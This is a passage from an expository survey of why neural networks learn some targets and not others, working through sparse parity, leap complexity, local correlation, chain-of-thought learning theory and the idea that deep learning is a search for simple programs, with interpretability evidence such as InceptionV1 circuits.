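K doesn't depend on the labels, so the argument applies equally to true and random labels. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found, that networks easily reach a low loss on both. For the same reason, the argument can't explain why only the networks trained on true labels generalise. Zhao adds that theorems for this regime may not explain feature learning, in which hidden units come to detect useful properties of the input. In the kernel regime, the features g(x) don't change during training.

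A network with fixed features is at a serious disadvantage on sparse parity. After training on m examples, its prediction is a weighted sum of m functions, one per example, which do not depend on the labels. Different parities are perpendicular, so the shares of each parity that these m functions can capture add up to at most m over all parities. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten hidden bits from 100, so with a million examples the network can capture on average at most 0.000006 per cent of a parity, however wide it is. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that, with k hidden bits out of n, the number of examples has to grow like nᵏ, even though about 50 are enough to identify the hidden bits in this case.

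Ordinary training can leave the kernel regime. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, one network with only ten hidden units and about 520 weights learned the parity of three bits out of 50. Under the linear formula, it would have 520 fixed features, which can capture less than three per cent of a typical parity among the 19,600 possible three-bit parities. The network learned its parity perfectly, so its features must have changed.

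### A loss surface without bad minima

Once the features change, the loss is no longer convex, and training might get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that two-layer linear networks have no such minima, and Kenji Kawaguchi later extended the result to any depth. But linear networks can compute only linear functions, so these results do not cover targets that are easy to compute but hard to learn.

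Furman and colleagues study the tree tensor network, a model that includes such targets. Each node in the tree receives a short list of numbers from each node below it. It forms every product that takes one number from each list, and outputs weighted sums of these products. For example, a node that receives the pairs (u₀, u₁) and (v₀, v₁) forms four products, so it has eight weights if it outputs a pair. If every node receives only one list, the model reduces to a linear network.

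The model can carry out logic if we write the bit 0 as (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). A node computes AND if its output is

( u₀v₀ + u₀v₁ + u₁v₀ , u₁v₁ )

and "exactly one of two" if its output is

( u₀v₀ + u₁v₁ , u₀v₁ + u₁v₀ )

For example, if the inputs are 1 and 0, the only nonzero product is u₁v₀. The first node then outputs (1, 0), which stands for 0, and the second outputs (0, 1), which stands for 1. A tree of such nodes can compute any Boolean formula in which each variable appears only once. The parity of n bits is one such formula, and it takes n − 1 nodes. Tree tensor networks can therefore express every parity, but gradient descent cannot learn them all efficiently.

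Furman and colleagues prove that if the network can express the target exactly, every local minimum of the squared loss that is also minimum-norm is a global minimum. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squares. For instance, if the output is the product of two weights, then 2 and 3 give the same output as √6 and √6, but the sums of squares are 13 and 12, so only the second setting is minimum-norm. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

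The minimum-norm condition is fairly mild. Training that starts at a minimum-norm setting and takes very small steps stays minimum-norm, and weight decay pulls other settings towards such a setting. Without the condition, Furman and colleagues prove the weaker result that from any setting that is not optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss increasing along the way.

### Flat saddle points

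The theorem holds for every target the network can express, so bad local minima cannot be what makes parity hard in this model. Furman and colleagues suggest the difficulty comes from saddle points.

Training can be extremely slow to leave a saddle. Suppose the output is the product of N weights and should equal 1. The point where all the weights are zero is a saddle, because the slope there is zero but raising all the weights together lowers the loss. If every weight starts at 0.1, the slope for each is only about 0.1^(N−1), because it depends on the product of the others. With a step size of 0.1, training takes roughly 100 steps to bring the output close to 1 with three weights, but more than 100 million with ten.

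For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every weight in the tree is ½. Each node then outputs (½, ½) for any input. The network's output can't be correlated with the parity until it depends on every bit. Each of the n/2 bottom nodes reads two bits, so all of them have to change, and so does the top node. If each of these nodes changes by a small amount t, the improvement is of order t^(n/2+1).

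Furman and colleagues prove that no direction does better than this, so the point is a saddle of order at least n/2. With 64 bits the exponent is 33, so halving the distance from the saddle reduces the largest possible improvement by a factor of more than eight billion. Abbe and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary networks. They describe it using leap complexity, which is roughly the largest number of new input variables that training must pick up at once.

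The saddle plausibly explains why parity is hard, but Furman and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent passes near it. Counterexamples show that the conditions of their theorem about local minima matter, since bad minima can appear if the setting is not minimum-norm, the network cannot express the target exactly, the loss is not the squared error, or the connections form a ring. Some ordinary nonlinear networks also have bad minima. Unlike a circuit, the formulas in a tree can't reuse an intermediate result.

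Even so, the model shows that a loss surface without bad minima can still be very slow to descend. To establish premise 5, Jacot would therefore have to prove his suggestion that very large networks have no barriers between minima, and also show that training leaves the saddle points quickly.

### Progress behind a flat loss curve

When sparse parity has few hidden bits, training does get past the long flat period in the loss. Barak and colleagues explained in 2022 how training makes progress during that period.

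Suppose the target is the parity of four hidden bits out of 101, with each bit written as 1 or −1. A ReLU that starts with the same positive weight on every bit is on when most of the bits are 1. If the loss is minus the correlation with the target, the slope for a bit depends on the average of the parity times that bit when the ReLU is on. Multiplying the parity by a hidden bit leaves the parity of the other three, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives the parity of five bits. A majority vote is more strongly correlated with the parity of three bits than with that of five, so the slope is about 0.0004 for each hidden bit and 0.00001 for each of the others.

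Detecting this difference in a single average would take between six and seven million examples. Small batches give much noisier slopes, but over many steps the noise tends to cancel while the slight bias toward the hidden bits adds up. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training revealed this progress while the loss was still flat.

They exactly analysed a simplified network that divides the inputs into k blocks with one hidden bit each, computes a weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the sums together. The slope for the weight of each hidden bit is the product of the weights of the other hidden bits, so as one weight grows, the others grow faster. If all the weights start at 1 and four of 100 input bits are hidden, their equations imply that three quarters of the training time passes before the error falls below 49 per cent. With 1,000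 input bits, about 98 per cent of the training time passes before the error falls that far.

Two observations rule out a blind search. If training were guessing at random, some runs would finish almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times even when they saw different examples. The networks could learn the parity of three bits out of 50 with 49 per cent of the labels flipped at random, which rules out Gaussian elimination because it fails when labels are noisy.

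The length of the flat period also depends on the training method. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) observe in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* that gradient descent changes a layer's weights much faster in some directions than in others. When they made all the speeds equal but kept the directions, the delay before networks generalised on sparse parity and modular arithmetic became much shorter or disappeared.

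### Trading width for data

With unlimited new examples, extra width did little to speed up training. Barak and colleagues trained networks with widths from one unit to three million to compute the parity of three bits out of 30, 40 or 50. Beyond a certain width, the typical number of steps stopped falling, although very slow runs became rarer.

Width is more useful when data are limited. In 2023, Edelman and colleagues reported about 200,000 training runs of two-layer ReLU networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden units. The networks learned the parity of k bits out of n, with k three or four and n from 50 to 300, using between 100 and a million training examples. Each run lasted up to 100,000 steps with batches of 32, and counted as a success if the test error fell to 10 per cent or less. Wider networks succeeded with far fewer than nᵏ examples. For some data set sizes, the success rate rose from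 zero to 100 per cent as the network got wider, and apart from random variation, extra width never reduced it. This is the opposite of what the VC bound suggests, since the bound gets worse as weights are added. More data, however, sometimes made success less likely.

According to Edelman and colleagues, extra width helps because a wider network is likely to have more units that start with the right connections by luck. In the earlier example, four of the 101 bits were hidden ones. If each unit starts connected to only 11 randomly chosen bits, about one unit in 12,400 is connected to all four hidden bits. In such a unit, the slope is about 0.014 for each hidden bit, 0.006 for each of the other seven, and zero for the bits it is not connected to. About 16,000 examples are enough to tell the hidden bits from the other seven, 400 times fewer than for a unit connected to every bit. A network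 with tens of thousands of units will probably contain a few of these lucky units.

They prove a theorem of this kind for networks whose units each start connected to s random bits. The width has to grow like (n/s)ᵏ, and the number of examples like s^(k−1) times a factor of about n². For k = 4, starting each unit with a tenth as many connections requires 10,000 times as many units but a thousandth as many examples.

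Luck can also make up for a shortage of other resources. Edelman and colleagues adapt the statistical query bound to show that, for some hidden set, the chance of success is at most about

2 × weights × steps × examples per step / number of candidate sets

With 20 hidden bits out of 100, a million weights, a million steps and a million examples per step, this is less than 0.4 per cent. The bound is too loose to explain the paper's own experiments, since even a network of ten units trained for the full 100,000 steps exceeds what the bound requires.

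They also tested wide networks, some with sparse starting connections, on 16 tabular data sets. Greater width generally helped on this natural data too. With all the data, the best networks made fewer errors than the best random forests, which combine many decision trees, on seven of the tasks, made more errors on eight, and tied on one. With one per cent of the data, the forests did better on 14 of the 16.

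### The complexity of finding a solution

A wide network may need most of its units only while it is learning. Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 units on the parity of five bits out of 50, kept the five units with the largest weights, and reset their weights to the starting values. When retrained on their own, these five units quickly learned the parity, while most sets of five units with new random weights did not.

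Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, compare the width needed to represent a parity with the width needed to discover it. They measure effective width, which is the smallest number of functions whose weighted sums approximate the output of every unit in a layer to a chosen accuracy. A thousand copies of one unit therefore have an effective width of 1.

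In their model, the learner receives the slopes with an error of up to τ, and leaves its hidden layer unchanged if all the reported slopes are zero. If the effective width is too small, the true slopes for some targets are all smaller than τ. Every report can then be zero, and the layer never changes. For the parity of k bits out of D inputs, the effective width at the start has to be about D^(k−1) × τ², ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. Averaging over N new examples gives an error of about 1/√N, so the requirement becomes

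effective width × N ≈ D^(k−1)

With four hidden bits out of 100, the right-hand side is a million. A layer with an effective width of 100 would need about 10,000 examples, and one with an effective width of 10,000 would need about 100. Once the hidden bits are known, about k units can represent the parity, whatever D is.

The formula makes two assumptions that may not hold in ordinary training. It assumes that new examples keep making the slopes more precise, which is strictly true only while the hidden layer stays the same. It also assumes that the relevant width is the one measured after replacing every weight with its absolute value. Without the second assumption, the minimum width that Singh and colleagues can prove is smaller by a factor of D. They show that the formula is achievable with specially designed units and a rule that, unlike gradient descent, reads the hidden bits from the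 slopes in a single step.

They ran experiments on the parity of three bits out of 5, 7, 9 or 11, adding up the estimated effective width over all the training steps. The total needed for a given accuracy grew roughly as D², as predicted. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because D² changes only by a factor of five over this range and even 11 bits give just 2,048 possible inputs. The estimates are also upper limits on the effective width.

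In a further test with ten input bits, the time needed to fit the training data fell as effective width increased, roughly as predicted. The time needed to predict new examples correctly also fell at first, but began to rise beyond a certain width. Singh and colleagues suspect that the output layer of such a network fits the data so quickly that little error remains to change the hidden layer. This resembles the kernel regime, where a network can reach a low loss without learning new features.

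The following table applies their formula to two sparse parities.

| | 4 hidden bits out of 100 | 4 hidden bits out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| XOR gates | 3 | 3 |
| Bits to name the hidden set | 22 | 36 |
| Effective width × examples, ignoring constants and logarithms | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The circuit is the same size in both cases and the description is only 14 bits longer, but finding the solution takes a thousand times more width or data. Circuit size and description length measure how complex a solution is, but premise 5 depends on how hard it is to find.

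The two need not change together, even when the number of inputs is fixed. The AND of four hidden bits out of 100 also takes three gates, and specifying which four takes the same 22 bits. But each hidden bit is easy to find separately, because the output is 1 in one case out of eight when that bit is 1 and never when it is 0.

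## Which targets gradient descent learns quickly

Training can find the bits of a target such as AND one at a time, but it can't do this for sparse parity. Circuit size doesn't separate the two kinds of target, but several theorists have proposed measures that do.

### Leap complexity

If we write bits as 1 and −1, every function of them is a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient. With 1 for true, for example,

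a AND b = ½ × (−1 + a + b + ab)

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, order these products and count the new bits each one adds. The target's leap complexity is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes the largest count as small as possible. For AND, the order a, b, ab adds at most one new bit at a time, so the leap is 1.

Now compare two targets that share their highest product:

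x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first function is the parity of three bits. Its only product introduces all three bits at once, so its leap is 3. The second is a staircase function, which introduces one bit at a time and so has a leap of 1. By most other measures, the staircase is more complicated. Computing it as x₁(1 + x₂(1 + x₃)) takes two multiplications and two additions, while parity takes only two multiplications. With 100 input bits, naming the three that matter takes 20 bits for the staircase, because their order counts, and 18 bits for parity.

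To see why the staircase is easier to learn, consider a hidden unit with a smooth nonlinear function and 100 inputs, whose weights all start at about 0.1. The slope for w₃ is the average of the target times x₃ times the steepness of the unit's function. For the parity, multiplying by x₃ leaves x₁x₂, and the average is then roughly w₁w₂, or 0.01. For the staircase, the slope for w₁ is large from the start because x₁ appears on its own. Once w₁ has grown, the product x₁x₂ gives a large slope for w₂, and w₃ follows in the same way. Ignoring constant factors, the slopes are:

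| Weight | Parity, at the start | Staircase, at the start | Staircase, once w₁ is about 1 | Staircase, once w₁ and w₂ are about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.01 | 1 | | |
| w₂ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | |
| w₃ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Detecting a slope of 0.01 in noise takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 examples. With n inputs, the starting weights are about 1/√n, so the number of examples needed grows like n².

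Abbe and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent, using one new example per step, learns a target with leap L in about n^(L−1) steps if L is at least 2, and about n steps if L is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table applies this to three targets with the same highest product, for n = 100 input bits. The last column gives the number of examples that a learner with fixed features needs, as in the kernel regime.

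| Target | Leap | Steps of gradient descent | Examples with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10,000,000,000 | 10¹² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 | 10¹² |
| Full staircase up to x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 | 10¹² |

Adding one product of three bits to the target makes training a million times faster. It doesn't speed up the learner with fixed features, because learning part of the target doesn't help that learner with the rest.

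In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on a target built from products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 of its 100 input bits, each product containing the one before. The target's leap is 5, because the last product adds five bits. The loss fell in four stages with long flat periods between them, and the last stage took about 100⁴ steps, in line with the rule. By the same rule, learning the 14-bit product on its own would take about 10²⁶ steps.

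The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose random starting weights favour no direction. The inputs must be independent, and either random bits or normally distributed. The target may depend on only a fixed number of them, however large n is, and the rule can fail for some exceptional choices of coefficients. Abbe and colleagues prove a narrower version for normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks with smooth units, and targets whose products are nested like those in the experiment, with leaps of at least 2. They also train the first layer before the second and stop the first layer's weights from growing too large. An earlier proof covers staircases with a leap of 1. Abbe and colleagues also show that when the inputs are bits, any learner relying only on noisy correlations with the target needs about n^L queries.

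Leap complexity can also underestimate the difficulty of targets that depend on many inputs. Suppose a target has each relevant bit as a separate term, plus a large parity of some of those bits. The single-bit terms reduce the leap to 1 and let gradient descent quickly find the relevant inputs. But the network still has to compute the large parity, which is difficult for networks that start from random weights, even when there is only one possible parity to learn.

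### The same circuit with different inputs

The leap depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, so that its average is 0.2. We can write each bit as 0.2 + u, where u averages zero, and the parity of three bits becomes

x₁x₂x₃ = 0.008 + 0.04(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + 0.2(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃

The circuit is the same as before, but the target now has lower terms that can guide training, as in a staircase.

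In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a network of 128 ReLUs to compute the parity of five bits out of 128. Training failed completely when each bit was equally likely to be 1 or −1, but the same network learned the parity perfectly when each bit had a 0.6 probability of being 1.

They explain the difference with a condition they call local correlation. It applies to circuits shaped like a binary tree, where each gate takes two bits and sends its output to at most one other gate. Every gate that affects the final output must be correlated with that output strongly enough to predict it better than a constant guess does.

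In the circuit (a OR b) AND (c OR d) with uniformly random input bits, the output is never 1 when a and b are both 0, and is 1 three quarters of the time for each of the other three combinations of a and b. A small part of the network that receives only a and b, and trains on the circuit's output, will therefore learn to treat 00 differently from 01, 10 and 11, which amounts to learning OR. If every gate is XOR instead, the output is 1 half of the time for all four combinations, so that part of the network has nothing to learn.

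Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that if the input bits are independent and the condition holds, gradient descent recovers the whole circuit, one layer at a time. The number of examples and steps is polynomial in the number of inputs and in 1/Δ, where Δ is the margin by which each gate beats the constant guess. The guarantee is loose. For the parity of five biased bits, where each hidden bit has a correlation of only 0.0016 with the output, the theorem requires about 660 billion examples. The network must also have the same tree structure as the circuit, and nobody knows that structure in advance for a practical task.

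They also show that for any tree of AND, OR and NOT gates, there is some distribution of inputs from which the same method recovers the circuit. Whether training succeeds therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the circuit. Two-layer networks with bounded weights need exponentially many units to compute some of these trees, so training can find some targets that need depth.

The evidence that natural data have local correlations is thin. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a small network on a single 3×3-pixel patch from each ImageNet photograph. The correct category was among its top five guesses 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing. So even a patch this small carries some information about the label, but this doesn't show that every intermediate step in recognising an object is also correlated with the label.

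### Deep targets need a shallow approximation

Shallow networks may be able to predict a target slightly better than chance even when only deep networks can compute it accurately. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove that gradient descent can train a deep network on such a target only if shallow networks have this slight advantage. If no three-layer network can do even slightly better than a constant guess, the deep network's loss hardly moves from its starting value.

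The reason is that each slope at the start of training is an average of the target times a fairly smooth function of the input. Wide three-layer networks can approximate all such functions. So if none of these networks correlates with the target, the smooth functions don't either, and every slope is close to zero.

Telgarsky's sawtooth is an example of a function that a deep network can represent exactly but can't learn by gradient descent from standard starting weights. With 30 layers, the sawtooth has about a billion segments. A smooth function takes almost the same value on neighbouring segments, so the sawtooth's ups and downs cancel when averaged.

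The theorem assumes exact gradients, and its technical conditions exclude ReLUs. The width of the three-layer networks can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the result is most informative for targets with few inputs. It doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, which can imitate other learning algorithms on a specially built network.

Malach and colleagues prove a sharper result, that an efficient statistical-query learner can do slightly better than guessing on a class of targets if and only if weighted sums of polynomially many fixed features can too. Staircases meet this condition easily. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, the first term accounts for a third of the variance, so the input bits are good enough features. Parities over an unknown set of bits do not meet the condition. However, meeting it guarantees only a slight advantage over guessing,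 and the learner may not improve beyond that.

### Learning from many labels

So far the learner has seen only the final output. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) proves that gradient descent can learn much deeper targets if each example comes with many labels. For a photograph, these might range from "curved line" through "leaf" to the name of a plant. The simplest labels must be easy functions of the input, and each of the others must be an easy function of simpler labels. "Easy" means that a low-degree polynomial separates positive from negative cases. The learner is not told which labels are simple.

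Daniely's network is residual, like Jacot's, and is trained one layer at a time. Within a layer, the hidden units keep their random incoming weights and only the outgoing weights change, which makes the training loss convex. The first layer learns the simplest labels, and its outputs then serve as inputs for the next level.

When the network first predicts a label correctly, its output may be only just on the right side of zero. The labels at the next level are easy functions of exact values of 1 and −1, but may not be easy functions of these weak outputs. Daniely shows that further layers keep reducing the loss on labels the network already predicts correctly. After enough layers, the outputs are close enough to 1 or −1 for the network to learn the next level.

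Earlier proofs that gradient descent can learn a class of targets covered only circuits whose depth grows like the logarithm of the number of inputs, or about ten levels for 1,000 inputs. Daniely's class includes circuits of polynomial depth. For any circuit of polynomial size, one can choose a set of labels that the network learns and that includes the circuit's final output. This holds even if the circuit computes a cryptographic function that no feasible method could learn from its inputs and outputs alone. The bounds on the network's width and the number of examples are polynomial but grow quickly. If there are N labels and each depends on two simpler ones, the bound on the width grows like N⁴ and the bound on the number of examples at least like N⁵.

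The theorem assumes that every training example comes with all of its labels. Daniely acknowledges that in practice examples usually have only one, and hopes that later work will remove the assumption. He argues that the internet supplies an enormous range of labels, from very simple to very complex, and that this may be why language models succeed.

To support this argument, Daniely models a human teacher as a circuit and each label as a majority vote among a few randomly chosen gates at one level. With enough labels, a suitable hierarchy almost certainly exists. For a circuit 1,000 gates wide, with votes among three gates, this could take around six million labels per level. The model shows how rich labelling could make a hard target learnable, but real labels are not random votes, and he does not test whether they form such a hierarchy.

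### Showing the intermediate steps

Language models can get similar help from a chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write before answering. It makes the parity of 20 hidden bits out of 100 much easier to learn. The first step gives the XOR of two hidden bits, and each later step XORs the previous result with one more hidden bit. If the first four hidden bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the first three steps are 1, 0 and 1. The 19th step gives the answer.

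A learner that sees the whole chain can work out each step separately by testing every pair of earlier bits (at most 6,903 pairs per step).

| | Final answer only | All 19 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates to test | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | At most 131,000 |
| Examples needed to be 99 per cent sure | 76 | 24 |

Showing the learner the steps reduces the number of examples by a factor of three and the number of candidates by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁵. The function from input to answer and its circuit are the same in both columns.

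Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, takes this idea as far as it will go. His predictors are linear, meaning that they choose each token by comparing weighted sums of the earlier ones. A linear predictor can't compute the XOR of two bits directly, but it can if it first writes down an intermediate bit u:

u = 1 if a + b ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

a XOR b = 1 if a + b − 2u ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

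A linear predictor can carry out any efficient computation by writing down the output of one circuit gate at a time. Malach proves that for every function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a set of step-by-step chains from which a linear predictor learns to approximate it. Training is easy because predicting each token is a separate linear problem. He also trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers from worked steps, and it did about as well as a transformer with seven billion weights.

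Someone has to supply the chains, however, and writing them for a new function requires already knowing how to compute it. Malach measures how much must be supplied by length complexity, the number of intermediate tokens needed to learn a target. Chains can be shorter if the learner can handle harder steps. In the parity example, combining up to four bits per step instead of two shortens the chain from 19 steps to seven, but raises the number of candidates per step from about 7,000 to about five million. Malach shows that about log n intermediate tokens can be enough to learn a parity of n bits.

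His predictors use different weights at each position, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the chain, T. A real language model applies the same weights at every step. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, analyse this case. If the next-token rules have VC dimension k, then apart from the dependence on the accuracy required, the number of examples is of the order of

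k × T when the learner sees only the final answers

k × log T when it sees the chains

When T is 1,000 steps, log T is only about 7. The logarithm comes from counting labellings. With m chains, the rule has to produce the right token at mT places instead of m, so the limit on the number of labellings rises from (em/k)ᵏ to (emT/k)ᵏ, whose logarithm grows with T only like log T. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that later work has removed the dependence on T, but with a larger factor for the complexity of the rule.

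The factor of T for final answers is unavoidable for some classes of rules. Joshi and colleagues show that it disappears when the class is finite, because a longer chain does not increase the number of rules counted in the Occam bound. Networks whose weights have limited precision form such a class. A million 16-bit weights, for example, give at most 2^16,000,000 rules for any length of chain.

The chains make a bigger difference to computing time. If a learner can efficiently find a rule that fits individual tokens, it can learn efficiently from chains of any polynomial length. Joshi and colleagues find that learning from final answers alone can be intractable even when the rule for each token is a simple linear threshold.

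### Steps that are still too large

Intermediate steps help only if each step is easy to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task whose steps are not. The input is 16 bits. For each input bit, the model writes a bit of its own choice and then a check bit, which must be the parity of the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous check bit. A model that guesses the check bits gets all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

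They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on 1,024 complete solutions. It learned the format but not the parities. They then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0.1 for one with only the right format. The average reward stayed at 0.1 because the model almost never found a correct solution to learn from.

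Their own method reveals the first part of a correct solution and has the model complete the rest. It reveals less of the solution next time if the model does well on that problem, and more if it does badly. When only the last step is missing, a guess is right half the time. The model learned the whole task in under 700 iterations.

Amani and colleagues explain this with an argument like the one behind leap complexity. In a complete solution, each step gives the model a parity of three unknown bits to learn. But when the model writes the last step itself, it tries both values of the bit it is free to choose, while everything before that bit stays the same. The check bit changes with the chosen bit, so the model can learn that the chosen bit matters, and only a parity of two unknown bits remains. According to the theory they cite, the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to the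 number of inputs instead of its square. This is a rough guide for a task with only 16 input bits, and they say that the argument simplifies how a real model learns.

The method also improved results on three sets of mathematics problems. Neither it nor standard reinforcement learning helped models whose earlier training had already covered most types of problem.

### Whether the same measures limit the number of examples

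Leap complexity and local correlation predict convergence better than circuit size does. They are distinct from circuit size, because both can change while the circuit stays the same, as with the biased parity. They don't capture everything that determines success, since a network's design or a set of worked steps can make the same target learnable. Furman and colleagues also point out that the theorems about these two measures apply only to particular families of targets.

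To support the common-basis claim, such a measure would also have to explain why networks need so few examples. Leap complexity governs how many examples stochastic gradient descent uses, because in the theory each step uses a new example. But a high leap hardly affects how many examples are needed when computing time is unlimited. The parity of six bits out of 100 has a leap of 6 and takes gradient descent about ten billion examples, although 37 are enough to identify the hidden bits with 99 per cent confidence. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples would reduce the number needed to about n^(L/2) for a target with leap L and n input bits, which is still a million for this parity.

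Targets with a low leap support the claim better than targets with a high one. If a target depends on a few inputs and has a leap of 1, a small network can represent it, and gradient descent should learn it in about n steps from about n examples. In this family, a leap of 1 is therefore enough for representation, generalisation and convergence together. It isn't necessary for the first two, though, so it can't explain why parity, which has a high leap, has a small circuit and needs few examples.

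It is also hard to check whether practical targets have this property. The definition of leap complexity assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the leap complexity of recognising a cat is undefined.

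## Deep learning as a search for programs, and rival explanations

Leap complexity is undefined for most practical tasks, so explaining how networks recognise cats requires studying trained networks instead. In January 2026, Furman used this kind of evidence to argue that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for simple programs. He uses the idea to explain approximation, generalisation and representational convergence together, and treats how training finds the programs as an open problem. Many researchers at leading AI companies already hold some version of the idea, so he doesn't present it as his own, but he assembled the evidence in one place.

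### An ideal learner and a practical one

Furman starts from a learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, which considers every possible program at once. A program of K bits starts with a weight of 2^(−K), and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. A 1,000-bit program that predicts a sequence well starts with at least a 2^(−1,000) share of the total weight, so the learner's loss over the whole sequence exceeds that program's loss by at most 1,000 bits. Over a million predictions, that is at most 0.001 bits per prediction. This guarantee holds without any assumption about where the data come from, but no computer can run the learner, and even its known approximations take exponential time.

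Furman assumes that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, an idea known as the physical Church–Turing thesis. If so, some program could generate the data, and learning means reconstructing that program, at least roughly. He hypothesises that gradient descent finds programs like those Solomonoff's learner would favour, but by a completely different method.

Furman uses "program" to mean a solution that combines simple pieces, each with few inputs. Every network is trivially a program because a computer can run it, but he claims that training creates further structure in the weights. He compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a grid of generic logic blocks that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The architecture corresponds to the grid and the weights to the configuration.

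On this account, small networks can represent practical targets because short programs can compute them. Networks trained on true labels generalise because a short program fits those labels, whereas only a lookup table fits random ones. A bigger network gives the search more room without weakening its bias towards short programs. Separate networks develop similar representations because only a few good programs exist for a task. Furman allows that networks may find a family of related programs rather than a single one, and that gradient descent itself may steer them towards the same family.

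His explanations of approximation and generalisation amount to premises 1 to 4 with programs in place of circuits, so they also need evidence that practical targets are simple, which is still missing. Representational convergence is a new source of evidence. Furman also appeals to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general learning methods with more data and computing power keep beating systems that rely on human expertise. In computer vision, for example, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors of image features. Furman takes this as a sign that the search is general-purpose, but any flexible learner with a suitable bias could produce the same trend.

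### Circuits in an image classifier

The grokking network that adds numbers as angles is the clearest case of a network learning an algorithm. Furman's main example from a realistic task is InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues looked for images that strongly activate the network's individual units. Units in the early layers respond to edges, textures and changes of colour, later ones to curves and corners, and deeper ones to eyes, wheels and windows.

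Olah and colleagues then traced the connections between layers. A unit that responds to dogs' heads has strong connections from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car detector combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in their expected positions. The same edge detectors help detect wheels, faces and buildings, much as Boolean circuits reuse intermediate results.

These findings are good evidence that training can build intermediate steps without labels for them. They don't show that the resulting circuit is the smallest for the task, or even particularly small. Part of the hierarchy also comes from the network's design. Each unit in such a network receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, so only deep units can respond to a whole head.

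Researchers have found algorithm-like parts in language models too. Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. These heads form abruptly during training, just as the model becomes much better at using information from earlier in a text. Furman describes such cases as proof that networks can learn algorithms, but accepts that they could be exceptions.

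### Networks that nobody can read

Few networks have yielded such clear results. Furman writes that existing tools usually explain only a small part of a large language model, and less convincingly. Single units often respond to several unrelated things. One might conclude that most networks contain nothing like a program.

Furman answers with a 2017 experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that ran early Atari games. They recorded the activity of individual transistors, and disabled transistors to see how the games changed. They learned little about how the chip works, because the same transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound. The chip runs programs, but their subroutines and variables don't correspond to single transistors. Furman suggests that networks also organise their programs at some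 level other than the single unit. He thinks the grokking network and InceptionV1 are unusually easy to interpret because of constraints such as strong weight decay and sparse connections.

The analogy shows that failing to find a program is weak evidence that none exists, but it isn't evidence that one does. We know the chip runs programs because engineers designed it to, and we have no such knowledge about a trained network. If both clear and unclear results fit the hypothesis, looking inside networks can't refute it.

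Causal abstraction is a stricter test. Researchers propose an algorithm and match each of its variables to some part of the network's activity. They then change that activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), trained networks often match an algorithm, but only after a translation such as a rotation, which mixes the activity of many units. This supports Furman's point that single units are the wrong place to look. However, a match is weaker evidence when researchers have more freedom in choosing the translation.

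*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) presents evidence against the view that training finds tidy programs. It studies small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates as input and gives its colour as output, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel. A short program for one of the pictures, a symmetrical skull, would describe one half and mirror it. In one network that draws the skull, the symmetry is visible in the internal activity. Networks trained on the same picture by stochastic gradient descent usually use separate pathways for the two sides, and the pathways interfere with each other. Their output is right, but their programs are longer than necessary. These networks are tiny, and whether large language models have the same defect is an open question.

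### Whether separate networks converge

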